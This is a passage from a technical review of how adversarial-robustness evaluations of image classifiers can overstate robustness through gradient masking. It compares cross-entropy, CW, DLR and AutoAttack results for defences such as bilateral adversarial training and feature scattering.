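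Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation. Without the classification loss on attacked images, it kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, slightly more than adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 16.5%, a difference of two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether these gains are real or come from a loss surface that was too difficult for even their strongest attack.

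### Ten and a hundred steps

Wang and Zhang also trained ImageNet networks and tested them against 10-step and 100-step attacks with a budget of 16. They compared these networks with one by Xie and colleagues, who had trained theirs on 30-step attacks with random targets. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are networks with 50 and 152 layers.

| Network | Clean (%) | Untargeted, 10 steps (%) | Untargeted, 100 steps (%) | Random target, 10 steps (%) | Random target, 100 steps (%) |
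|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 45.8 | 24.5 |
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-152 | 63.9 | 19.8 | 7.4 | 46.5 | 26.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 |

The ResNet-50 network loses almost three quarters of its remaining accuracy under the untargeted attack and nearly half under the targeted one. Between the two larger networks, Wang and Zhang's lead under the untargeted attack shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.1, and their deficit under the targeted attack grows from 6.0 points to 15.1. They also claim a clear improvement over adversarial logit pairing, 45.8% against 27.9%, but that comparison uses 10 steps, and the table has no 100-step figure for logit pairing.

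The attacks with 10 steps use a step size of 1.6 levels, and those with 100 steps use 1 level. The table below compares the total length of the steps (their number times their size) with the width of the permitted range, which is twice the budget.

| Attack | Steps × size | Levels covered | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10, CE20 | 20 × 2 | 40 | 16 |
| Kannan and colleagues, ImageNet, longest attack | 10 × 2 | 20 | 32 |
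| Wang and Zhang, ImageNet, 10 steps | 10 × 1.6 | 16 | 32 |
| Wang and Zhang, ImageNet, 100 steps | 100 × 1 | 100 | 32 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST, default | 40 × 2.55 | 102 | 153 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, MNIST, longer attack | 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 153 |

The 10-step attacks on ImageNet can't cross the allowed range. If the random start shifts a colour value by −16, ten steps of 1.6 only bring it back to its original value. The 40-step attack on MNIST has the same problem, despite having twice as many steps as CE20. The models may therefore have kept some of their accuracy because these attacks stopped before they could reach large parts of the budget, and not because of the loss surface.

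### What a falling or flat column shows

If accuracy is lower at 100 steps than at 20, the 20-step attack had not converged. It missed adversarial examples on at least as many images as the difference between the two figures. The 100-step attack may not have converged either, and accuracy that is still falling steeply at 100 steps suggests that it hasn't.

A drop in accuracy with more steps does not establish gradient masking either, since more steps also lower accuracy on Mądry's network. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of steps, and regard a defence that reaches zero after 100 steps as more resistant than one that reaches zero after 10. The first defence does take more computation to break, but anyone who has the model's weights can easily run 90 more steps.

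Some papers cite a fall in accuracy with more attack steps as evidence that their gradients are sound. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports 76.81% accuracy after one step and 44.83% after 40. This comparison is the first of five checks for gradient masking from Athalye and colleagues. Wang and Zhang's first network would also pass it, with 99.1% accuracy after one step and 0.0% after seven. A model fails this check only if more steps make the attack weaker. The 2021 defence passed all five checks, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 39.43%, 5.4 points below the 40-step figure.

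Accuracy that stays flat as steps increase is harder to interpret than accuracy that falls, because an attack can stop making progress while adversarial examples remain. The accuracy of Wang and Zhang's best CIFAR-10 model barely changed between 200 and 1,000 steps, but other attacks later broke it. Restarts and other step sizes are better tests than more steps of the same size, and Mądry and colleagues' restarts support their claim of convergence.

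The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the attack uses them well. With a fixed step size and the same starting point, the first 20 steps of CE100 are exactly CE20, and the other 80 continue from where CE20 ended. Croce and Hein describe such an attack as agnostic of the budget, meaning the number of steps available. Their version of PGD adapts to the budget from the start, keeping its steps large for longer when more are available. In their tests, the loss rose more slowly at first with a larger budget but ended higher.

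## Two defences on which cross-entropy attacks fail and CW attacks succeed

More steps exposed the one-step and logit-pairing networks, but they help very little when the cross-entropy gradient is zero from the start. Two defences from 2019 show this. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, trained a network by moving its decision boundary away from the training images. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual training loss with one that doesn't use softmax. Croce and Hein later attacked the released CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of a quarter of the budget and five restarts:

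| Network | Clean (%) | Reported by its authors (%) | CE100 (%) | CW100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 78.94 | 40.28 | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues, plain | 93.52 | 31.4 | 85.73 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 80.89 | 55.0 | 56.04 | 44.41 | 43.48 |

Accuracy under the two losses differs here by 39, 85 and 12 points, compared with about one point on Mądry's network. Accuracy under CW100 is always within a point of accuracy under AutoAttack.

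### Moving the decision boundary

For an image of class $y$, the decision boundary is the set of points where

$$F(x) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

is zero. This is the CW loss with its sign reversed. Atzmon and colleagues search for a point $p$ on this boundary for each training image and measure its distance $d$ from the image. If the network classifies the image correctly, the training loss is $\max(0, \varepsilon_{\text{train}} - d)$, which pushes the boundary away until it is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ from the image. If the network gets the image wrong, the loss pulls the boundary towards it instead. On CIFAR-10 they set $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ to 0.045, somewhat more than the test budget of 0.031.

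The difficulty is that $p$ comes out of a search, while training needs to know how $p$ would move if the weights changed. With $\theta_0$ for the current weights, they use

$$p(\theta) = p - \frac{\nabla_x F(p; \theta_0)}{\|\nabla_x F(p; \theta_0)\|^2}\, F(p; \theta).$$

At the current weights, $F$ is zero and the formula returns $p$ itself. If a change in the weights raises $F$ at $p$, $p$ lies inside the region of class $y$, and the formula moves the boundary point outwards, against the gradient.

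Multiplying all the logits by 100 would multiply both $F$ and its gradient by 100, and these factors cancel in the formula. Neither the boundary nor the training loss would change, so nothing in this loss keeps the logits small.

Atzmon and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of adversarial training on ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers, using attacks with 20 steps:

| Training | Clean (%) | CE20 (%) | CW20 (%) |
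|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 81.0 | 47.29 | 46.58 |
| TRADES | 83.04 | 53.31 | 51.36 |
| Moving the boundary | 81.3 | 79.74 | 43.17 |

If they had reported only CE20, their network would have appeared to lead TRADES by 26 points, but under CW20 it trails by 8. They discovered the weakness while revising the paper and added the CW results, so the robust accuracy they reported was only 3 points higher than under AutoAttack. They attribute the weakness to large gradients at the boundary. If $F$ rises steeply there, even an image close to the boundary can have a true-class logit far above the others, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

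The method doesn't always have this effect. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the same training left 38.45% accuracy under CE20 and 38.54% under CW20.

In their MNIST results, an attack without access to the defended network's gradients beat one with access, which is a standard symptom of gradient masking. A white-box cross-entropy attack left 99.23% accuracy, while adversarial images generated against a network trained by Mądry's method left 97.78%. The white-box CW attack was stronger than both, leaving 97.35%, but it also missed many adversarial examples, since Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, later lowered the accuracy to 90.86%.

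### Dividing the logits

Croce and Hein tested whether the size of the logits caused the cross-entropy attack to fail. They divided the logits of Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images. They also counted how many gradient entries were exactly zero on the images the network classified correctly.

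With the original logits, nearly every entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack work again and give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Carlini and Wagner had used the same fix against defensive distillation, where they knew the factor from the training temperature.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with two classes. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the other by 150. The wrong class's coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient is its probability, $1/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the logits:

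| Logits divided by | Gap | Coefficient, exact | In single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 7×10⁻⁶⁶ | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Since PGD keeps only the signs, a coefficient of 3×10⁻⁷ can already be enough.

Division changes none of the classifier's predictions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. A large fall in measured accuracy therefore means that the original attack was failing. A small fall is less informative, because division also changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes, which can shift the result even on a network with sound gradients. If accuracy doesn't fall at all, the gradients may still be masked in some other way.

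### Training without softmax

Pang and colleagues objected to softmax cross-entropy for a different reason. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by moving its features (the numbers in the last layer before the logits) further out. They argue that this spreads the training images thinly through feature space, whereas learning robustness requires many examples close together.

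Their replacement gives each class a fixed centre $\mu_i$ in that space and penalises the squared distance between an image's features $v$ and the centre of its class:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|v - \mu_y\|^2$$

They choose the centres before training, all at the same distance from the origin and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For example, three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The trained network can still predict with softmax, using $v \cdot \mu_i$ as the logit of class $i$. The highest logit then belongs to the centre nearest to $v$.

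With ten classes and a distance of 10, the inner product of two different centres is −100/9, or about −11. An image whose features lie exactly on its class's centre therefore has a logit of 100 for the true class and about −11 for each of the other nine. This gap of about 111 is large enough for every cross-entropy coefficient to underflow, so a network that has learned this task well would put its images where a cross-entropy attack gets no gradient. Croce and Hein did not report the rescaling test for this network, so this explanation is inferred from the training loss, but it fits the 85.73% under CE100.

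Pang and colleagues did not rely on cross-entropy attacks. Knowing that an attack should suit the defence, they ran PGD on their own training loss, so that each step tried to move the features away from the correct centre. They called this an adaptive attack. The trouble is that moving away from one centre doesn't necessarily bring the features closer to another. The next table starts with features exactly on the correct centre and moves them by 7.5 in two different directions:

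| Features | Training loss | True-class logit minus a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct centre | 0 | 111 |
| Moved outwards from the origin | 28.1 | 194 |
| Moved towards the rival's centre | 28.1 | −0.7 |

Both moves raise the loss equally, but the first makes the correct answer more secure and only the second produces an error. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $v - \mu_y$, which points from the correct centre to the current features, so it does little to steer the attack towards the second move. The gradient of the CW loss is $\mu_i - \mu_y$, which always points from the correct centre to the strongest rival's centre.

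On the plain network, which has 110 layers, attacking the training loss worked much better than attacking cross-entropy, but Croce and Hein report that it still left an apparent accuracy of 31.4%, compared with 0.54% for CW100. On a 32-layer version, Pang and colleagues measured 36.0% after 10 steps and 24.8% after 50, and found that 100 or 200 steps made no real difference. They also used restarts, so their attack had converged by the usual checks.

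They also compared it with an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network. As they raised the number of queries per estimate, accuracy on the 32-layer network fell from 57.0% to 41.0% and then 37.0%. They took this fall towards the white-box result as evidence against gradient masking, but the comparison only showed that one imperfect attack was stronger than another. Their results with the original CW attack should have caused more concern. The average ℓ2 perturbation it needed was 0.07 for an ordinary network, 0.17 for theirs, and 0.63 or more for adversarially trained ones. These distances don't determine accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget, but by this measure their network was much closer to an undefended network than to an adversarially trained one.

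The adversarially trained version is a milder case because it has substantial robustness. Attacking the training loss reduced its accuracy to 55.0%, hardly better than the 56.04% from attacking cross-entropy, while CW100 reduced it to 44.41%. At 55.0% the network appears far more robust than Mądry's, which had a reported accuracy of 47.04%, but under AutoAttack it is slightly less robust, at 43.48% against 44.04%. It is also much smaller than Mądry's network, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the new loss improves on cross-entropy in adversarial training.

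### Why more cross-entropy steps would not have helped

When the whole gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, however many steps it takes.

The results for Atzmon and colleagues' network fit this closely. Their 20-step attack left 79.74% accuracy, and a single run of Croce and Hein's 100-step attack with a shrinking step size left 79.67%, a difference of 7 images in 10,000. With five restarts, accuracy was 78.94% at step sizes of a tenth, a quarter and twice the budget, both with and without momentum, and also with the shrinking step size. A reader could easily take these seven identical results as a sign of convergence.

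Restarts helped a little because each one tries a new random perturbation, which may cause an error by itself or land where some gradient remains. Going from one run to five lowered accuracy on the plain network of Pang and colleagues from 89.48% to 85.58%, still 85 points above its accuracy under CW.

Comparison with an attack that doesn't use gradients would have made the failure obvious. Square Attack left 47.99% accuracy on the network of Atzmon and colleagues and 35.82% on the plain network of Pang and colleagues, far less than cross-entropy attacks left on either.

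### Logits that are too small

The CW loss works with large logits, but Croce and Hein warned that extremely small ones could make its gradient round to zero. If a designer multiplied all the logits by 10⁻⁴³, logits of 4 and 2 would become 4×10⁻⁴³ and 2×10⁻⁴³, which single precision can still tell apart. A gradient entry of 0.001 would become 10⁻⁴⁶ and round to zero. The classifier would work as before, but PGD with the CW loss would not move from its starting point. An attacker who could inspect the network would remove the factor, but someone running a standard CW100 might not notice it.

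Small logits can also make cross-entropy attacks less effective even when nothing underflows. Xu and colleagues tested hypersphere embedding, a training method that divides the features and the class weights by their lengths, so that the logits become cosines between −1 and 1. When they added it to TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.23% to 61.45% under CE20, but fell from 52.67% to 52.08% under CW20 and from 50.06% to 49.86% under AutoAttack. They suggest that the apparent gain comes from the effect of the rescaled logits on the cross-entropy attack.

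Accuracy under CW can also greatly overestimate robustness, as it does for a network by Jin and Rinard. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found that the network's logits were close to zero. Using Croce and Hein's version of PGD, they measured 52.33% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 47.78% with the CW loss. Their own loss, Jitter, lowered accuracy to 7.54%.

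Jitter divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them and multiplies by a constant before softmax. It then measures the distance between the resulting probabilities and the one-hot vector for the correct class, and adds random noise to make the attack more likely to try different wrong classes. Normalising the logits accounts for most of the improvement on this network. Adding only this step to the cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%.

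Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little between steps when softmax receives nearly equal logits. Another possible reason is that the cross-entropy gradient is then spread almost evenly over the nine wrong classes. Neither reason explains the poor result with CW, which uses no softmax and always targets the highest-scoring wrong class.

Jitter was the strongest of four losses, including DLR, the scale-free loss in AutoAttack, on all 19 networks tested. On 16 of them it beat the next best loss by a point or less, so normalisation matters a great deal on a few networks and very little on most. Normalisation also has a weakness, because adding 1,000 to every logit doesn't change any prediction but makes normalised logits that were 1, 0.5 and 0.25 nearly equal.

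Xu and colleagues normalise the logits differently in their attack, SI-PGD. A logit is normally the length of the class's weight vector, times the length of the feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. SI-PGD keeps only the cosines, multiplies them by 15, and applies softmax and cross-entropy. Its result stayed stable when they rescaled a network's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. On seven published CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.2 points lower under 20 steps of SI-PGD than under CW20. On TRADES, for example, accuracy was 57.16% under cross-entropy, 55.45% under CW and 55.27% under SI-PGD. CW20 was only 1 to 4 points stronger than CE20 on these networks, so they are a poor test of how well SI-PGD works against severe masking.

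Ignoring the lengths is a drawback because the largest cosine doesn't always belong to the predicted class. If two classes have weight vectors of length 2 and 1 and cosines of 0.5 and 0.8, the first has the higher logit despite its smaller cosine. SI-PGD was also weaker than CW20 on networks that Xu and colleagues had trained with a cosine term in the loss. One of these kept 53.56% accuracy under CW20 and 54.77% under SI-PGD. When they raised the multiplier in the training loss from 15 to 60, accuracy was 52.20% under CW20 and 58.47% under SI-PGD. The attack most closely matched to the defence was therefore weaker than plain CW, as was the attack that Pang and colleagues built from their own training loss.

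## Bilateral adversarial training and feature scattering, where every column was too high

On the networks of Atzmon and Pang, accuracy under CW100 was within a point of accuracy under AutoAttack, so the lowest column was nearly right. It was far too high for bilateral adversarial training and feature scattering, two defences by the pair of researchers who introduced the CE and CW labels. Their own tables show more than 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each defence under both CE100 and CW100. AutoAttack later lowered one to 26.93% and the other to 36.64%, both well below the 44.04% of Mądry's network.

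### Perturbing the image and the label

Wang and Zhang first measured the loss gradient with respect to the image on CIFAR-10. Its squared length averaged 395 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They suspected that small gradients help make a network robust, and reasoned that if the gradient is extremely small, gradient attacks will probably fail however many steps they take.

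This is true of both robust networks and networks that mask their gradients. If the gradient is small at every point within the budget, the loss can't rise much anywhere, and a network that starts with a low loss is robust. A small gradient at only the original image, or at the few points that a training attack visits, doesn't guarantee robustness.

Bilateral adversarial training tries to lower both the loss and its gradient by perturbing the label as well as the image:

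$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x',\,y'} \; L(x', y'; \theta)$$

The image $x'$ comes from a one-step attack with a random start that pushes towards the likeliest wrong class. The label $y'$ is the new part. An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The perturbed label moves an amount $\varepsilon_y$ from the true class to the wrong ones, and gives most of it to the classes that the network currently considers least likely, since that raises the loss most. With $v_k = -\log p_k$, the share of wrong class $k$ is

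$$y'_k = \varepsilon_y \, \frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\sum_{j} (v_j - v_{\min} + \gamma)},$$

where the sum runs over the wrong classes, $v_{\min}$ is the smallest of their values, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. Wang and Zhang then choose the largest $\varepsilon_y$ that keeps the true class's share at least β times as large as any other. On CIFAR-10 they set β to 9.

Suppose a four-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. With β = 9, the perturbed label is 0.876 for the true class and 0.0003, 0.026 and 0.097 for the others. Among the wrong classes, the one at 0.01 gets the largest share, so training on this label tends to even out their probabilities. Once they are equal, the formula gives them equal shares, as in the existing technique of label smoothing. With ten classes and β = 9, the smoothed label is 0.5 for the true class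 and 0.056 for each of the other nine.

The best bilateral adversarial training model, R-MC-LA+, is named for its random start (R), its use of the "most confusing" wrong class as the attack's target (MC), its "label adversary" (LA), and its longer training schedule (+). It was trained against an attack with a budget of 4, half the budget used in testing.

### Scattering the features

A year later, Zhang and Wang proposed a training attack that doesn't use labels. They wanted to avoid label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the true class. Their attack perturbs a whole batch of images to move the batch's features as far as possible. The features here are the network's outputs just before softmax.

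To measure how far a batch has moved, they use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another:

$$D = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(x_i, x'_j)$$

The cost $c$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the features of clean image $x_i$ and those of perturbed image $x'_j$. $T_{ij}$ is the amount of $x_i$ matched to $x'_j$, and the total amount matched is the same for every image.

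Suppose that in a batch of two, each perturbed image has moved away from its own clean version, to distances of 0.5 and 0.6, but has ended up near the other clean image, at distances of 0.1 and 0.2. The average distance is 0.55 when each perturbed image is matched to its own clean version and 0.15 when it is matched to the other, so $D$ is the smaller value, 0.15. The attack therefore gains little by making two images trade places and has to move the batch as a whole away from the clean images.

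The attack takes one step of 8 from a random start, and the network then trains on the perturbed images with cross-entropy and label smoothing of 0.5. Zhang and Wang point out that this is no longer a minimax problem, because the attack maximises one quantity while training minimises another. Even if the attack maximised its own objective perfectly, it would not find the image with the highest classification loss, so a low training loss is weaker evidence of worst-case robustness than it would be in Mądry's formulation.

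### The printed columns

The table gives both defences' CIFAR-10 results with the usual test budget of 8.

| Network | Clean (%) | CE20 (%) | CW20 (%) | CE100 (%) | CW100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, retrained in 2018 | 88.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 48.1 |
| Bilateral, training budget 8 | 91.0 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Bilateral, training budget 4 | 92.9 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 60.7 |
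| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Wang and Zhang also attacked the budget-4 model with 1,000 steps, which left 61.4% accuracy under cross-entropy and 59.3% under CW. They noted that these results were very close to those with 200 steps. The test was thorough by 2018 standards, with two losses, a random start and far more steps than most papers used.

The 2019 feature scattering paper claims a 13.0-point lead over bilateral training under CE20, but it compares against the version trained at a budget of 8. Against the stronger budget-4 version, feature scattering leads by 3.6 points under CE20 and trails by 0.1 points under CW100.

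### The black-box checks

Both papers checked for gradient masking by attacking their defended network with images made on an undefended network and on a second copy of the defended one. If such images fool a network more often than a white-box attack does, its gradients must be masked.

| Source of the attacked images | Bilateral, accuracy (%) | Feature scattering, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, CE20 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
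| Second copy of the defence, CE20 | 71.0 | 81.6 |
| The network itself (white-box), CE20 | 55.3 | 70.5 |

The white-box attack was the strongest in both cases. Wang and Zhang concluded that their bilateral models do not suffer from gradient masking, and Zhang and Wang concluded that their feature scattering training had not ended in a degenerate solution. The bilateral check used a model trained with a budget of 8, not the model behind the headline result.

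Transferring images from either source network could show little about gradient masking. Images made on an undefended network transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones, and Mądry's network kept 86.0% accuracy against them. A second copy of the defence probably has the same misleading gradients, so an attack that fails on one copy will also produce weak images for the other. The check can catch severe masking, such as that caused by one-step training, but a moderately masked network would probably pass it, as would a robust one.

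An attack that queries the defended network directly would have been more informative. Wang and Zhang knew of such attacks but left them out because they reasoned that attackers with more information are stronger. This is true of the best possible attacker, but a particular gradient attack can do worse than one that ignores gradients.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested the released networks with AutoAttack in 2020, including two bilateral models that their appendix names R-MOSA-LA-4 and R-MC-LA-4. AutoAttack lowered one model's accuracy from a reported 58.6% to 29.35% and the other's from 66.9% to 26.93%. The 66.9% is the CE20 figure of the R-MC-LA+ model trained with a budget of 4, so the 26.93% belongs to R-MC-LA-4. The name MOSA doesn't appear in the 2018 paper.

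The next table breaks the result down by attack. The CE, CW and DLR rows with a stated step size show plain PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. DLR is AutoAttack's rescaled version of the CW loss, and FAB searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Attack | Mądry (%) | Feature scattering (%) | Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE, step 2 | 44.83 | 66.79 | 69.10 |
| CE, step 16 | 46.46 | 57.31 | 61.03 |
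| CW, step 2 | 45.82 | 55.30 | 65.86 |
| CW, step 16 | 47.47 | 48.59 | 56.71 |
| DLR, step 2 | 46.30 | 54.73 | 49.01 |
| DLR, step 16 | 48.13 | 46.57 | 35.15 |
| DLR, shrinking step | 46.03 | 48.96 | 36.58 |
| DLR, shrinking step, nine fixed targets | 44.28 | 37.29 | 29.73 |
| FAB, nine fixed targets | 44.75 | 38.48 | 29.10 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 59.12 | 66.77 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 36.64 | 26.93 |

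On Mądry's network, every gradient attack gives a result within about 4 points of AutoAttack's. On the other two networks, the results span 30 and 40 points, and the two attacks that correspond to CE100 and CW100 are among the weakest.

Croce and Hein give the drop from reported accuracy as 40.0 points for the bilateral model and 24.0 for feature scattering. The reported accuracy is the CE20 result for the bilateral model but the CW100 result for feature scattering. Measured from the CW100 result in both papers, the drops are 33.8 and 24.0 points.

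The released bilateral network also resists PGD better than the paper's table suggests. Its accuracy was 65.86% under CW100 with five restarts, while the published figure is 60.7%, averaged over three networks, with no mention of restarts. The released network's gradients may be more masked than the average network's.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, came within a point of CW100 on the bilateral network and beat CE100 by more than 2 points. On Mądry's network, it trailed both by more than 7 points. On the bilateral network, it was about as strong as 100 gradient steps from five starting points, which is a clear sign that the network's gradients are of little use to an attack.

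### Too many equal rivals

Part of the explanation lies in which wrong class the attack pursues. The training label suggests how this goes wrong. A network that fits a smoothed label of 0.5 exactly has a true-class logit about 2.2 above the other nine, which are all tied. With a gap this small, the cross-entropy gradient doesn't round to zero as it did for Atzmon's network. The difficulty is where the losses direct their push:

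| Loss | True class | First wrong class | Second wrong class | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.5 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| CW | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0 |

When the rival classes are nearly tied, cross-entropy pushes them all up about equally and pushes the true class down nine times as hard as it pushes any one of them up. CW picks one rival, but the choice is almost arbitrary and may change at the next step. DLR divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In a tie, this stops the loss from pushing the true class down and makes it push one rival ahead of another, so the attack commits to a class early.

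This is an idealised case, since real networks don't fit their labels exactly, but it agrees with the bilateral results. Replacing CW with DLR, while keeping the same steps and restarts, lowered accuracy from 65.86% to 49.01%. On feature scattering, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so ties between rival classes can't be the only cause there.

Fixing the target class for the entire run made the attack stronger on feature scattering. The shrinking-step attack on the DLR loss left 48.96% accuracy without a fixed target and 37.29% when Croce and Hein ran it once for each of the nine wrong classes. The targeted version used nine runs per image instead of five, but the extra runs explain little of this difference. With cross-entropy, going from one run to five lowered accuracy on this network by only 2.4 points, from 64.42% to 62.03%. The 11.7-point gain from fixed targets is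 also far larger than the 1.8 to 2.5 points that Gao and colleagues found over the CW loss on four datasets.

### Imbalanced gradients

Linxi Jiang, Xingjun Ma and co-authors described another way for a margin attack to go wrong in 2020, which they called imbalanced gradients. The gradient of the CW loss is a difference of two terms:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$$

The first term raises the rival class's logit and the second lowers the true class's. PGD adds the two terms and keeps only the sign of the sum. If the true-class term is +3 for a colour value and the rival's term is −1, the sum is +2 and the value goes up, as it would without the rival's term. When one term is larger for nearly every colour value, the attack in effect optimises that term alone.

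For a small step this is still the best choice, since it raises the margin fastest, but over many steps it can lead to a worse result. Suppose the margin starts at −2.2. Lowering the true class's logit raises the margin quickly at first, but by no more than 1.5 in total. Raising the rival's logit requires the opposite pixel changes and works more slowly at first, but could eventually add 2.5. The attack lowers the true class's logit and ends at −0.7, where the network still classifies the image correctly. Raising the rival's logit would have brought the margin to +0.3, producing an adversarial example. Restarts don't help much if the same term dominates wherever the attack begins.

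Their remedy, the margin decomposition attack, splits the loss into its two terms and works in two stages. The first stage follows the gradient of only one term, alternating between the two across restarts. The second follows the gradient of the full margin from where the first ended. Starting by raising only the rival's logit can lead the attack to perturbations within the budget that ordinary CW100 never reaches.

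The idea also explains why the CE and CW columns can both be wrong. Both losses contain the true-class term, so if that term dominates, the two attacks take nearly the same steps. Switching the loss then changes the attack much less than the column headings suggest.

### What a very large step gains

Raising the step size from 2 to 16, the full width of the permitted range, weakens CW100 on Mądry's network, where accuracy under attack rises by 1.7 points. The same change strengthens the attack on the other two networks, lowering accuracy by 6.7 points on feature scattering, from 55.30% to 48.59%, and by 9.2 points on the bilateral network.

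An attack with small steps climbs to a nearby peak in the loss, while one with large steps tests a hundred widely spaced corners of the perturbation budget, any of which may be misclassified.

Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, got around the same obstacle by attacking an intermediate layer of the defended network. They trained a classifier on that layer's features, then ran 100 steps of PGD against the classifier's loss. The resulting images also fooled the complete network in seven defences, including feature scattering and the level-set network of Atzmon and colleagues. Yu and colleagues suggest that a loss surface can be flat with respect to the image while the features inside the network are not. For feature scattering, ordinary PGD steps can find adversarial examples once the gradient no longer has to pass through the last layers, which suggests that the gradient stops being useful in those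 layers.

### How much label smoothing contributed

Both defences train on heavily smoothed labels, and the papers' own ablations show how much of the apparent robustness came from them. In the table, Wang and Zhang change only the labels and keep the training budget at 8:

| Training images | Labels | Clean (%) | CE20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack, likeliest wrong class | Ordinary | 89.9 | 43.4 |
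| Same | Smoothed by 0.5 | 91.1 | 53.3 |
| Same | Perturbed, β = 9 | 90.7 | 55.3 |
| Mądry's seven-step attack | Ordinary | 88.0 | 47.6 |
| Same | Perturbed, β = 9 | 86.8 | 53.2 |

With ordinary labels, the one-step network is less robust than Mądry's. Plain label smoothing adds 9.9 points, which accounts for the network's entire lead, and the more elaborate perturbed label adds another 2.

In one ablation, Zhang and Wang replaced feature scattering with random noise and kept all other settings, including label smoothing, so the network was trained without any attack. It had 29.9% accuracy under CE20 and 18.3% under CE100, while a network with standard training had 0.0% under both. Noise and smoothed labels are unlikely to have made almost a third of the images robust, and the drop of 11.6 points between 20 and 100 steps suggests that CE20 was failing to find adversarial examples.

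It is less certain why smoothing has this effect. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the true class becomes more probable, but with a smoothed label it rises again if that probability goes too high. Training therefore pulls the logits towards one fixed pattern on every training image, attacked or not. This resembles logit squeezing and logit pairing, which also keep logits small or similar. Mosbach and colleagues found that those methods create many separate peaks in the loss. Jiang, Ma and co-authors likewise associated label smoothing with imbalanced gradients.

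Label smoothing can't be the only cause, though. The bilateral models trained with budgets of 8 and 4 used the same β, but halving the training budget raised CE20 accuracy by 9.4 points. The ablations also don't establish that the gain from smoothing was entirely false, since Wang and Zhang compared smoothed with ordinary labels only under cross-entropy attacks of at most 20 steps.

### Warning signs in the tables

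Feature scattering's own tables contained two strong warnings. On CIFAR-10, CW100 was 8.0 points stronger than CE100, while on the Mądry network in the same table it was 0.6 points weaker. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the difference was 15.6 points, 46.2% against 30.6%. The other warning came from SVHN:

| SVHN network | CE20 (%) | CE100 (%) | CW20 (%) | CW100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
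| Mądry, retrained in 2019 | 47.9 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Feature scattering | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 50.8 |

Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 lowered feature scattering's accuracy by 10.9 points under cross-entropy and 10.5 under CW, so neither 20-step attack had converged, and nothing in the table suggests that the 100-step attacks had either. The CIFAR-10 results were more reassuring, but they also show some sign of incomplete convergence. Accuracy under cross-entropy seemed to plateau at 70.9%, 70.5% and 70.3% after 10, 20 and 40 steps, but fell to 68.6% at 100.

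These signs were enough to distrust the CE column and to call for further attacks, but they did not show how large the error was. A cautious reader would have taken the lowest CIFAR-10 figure, 60.6%, which was still 24 points too high.

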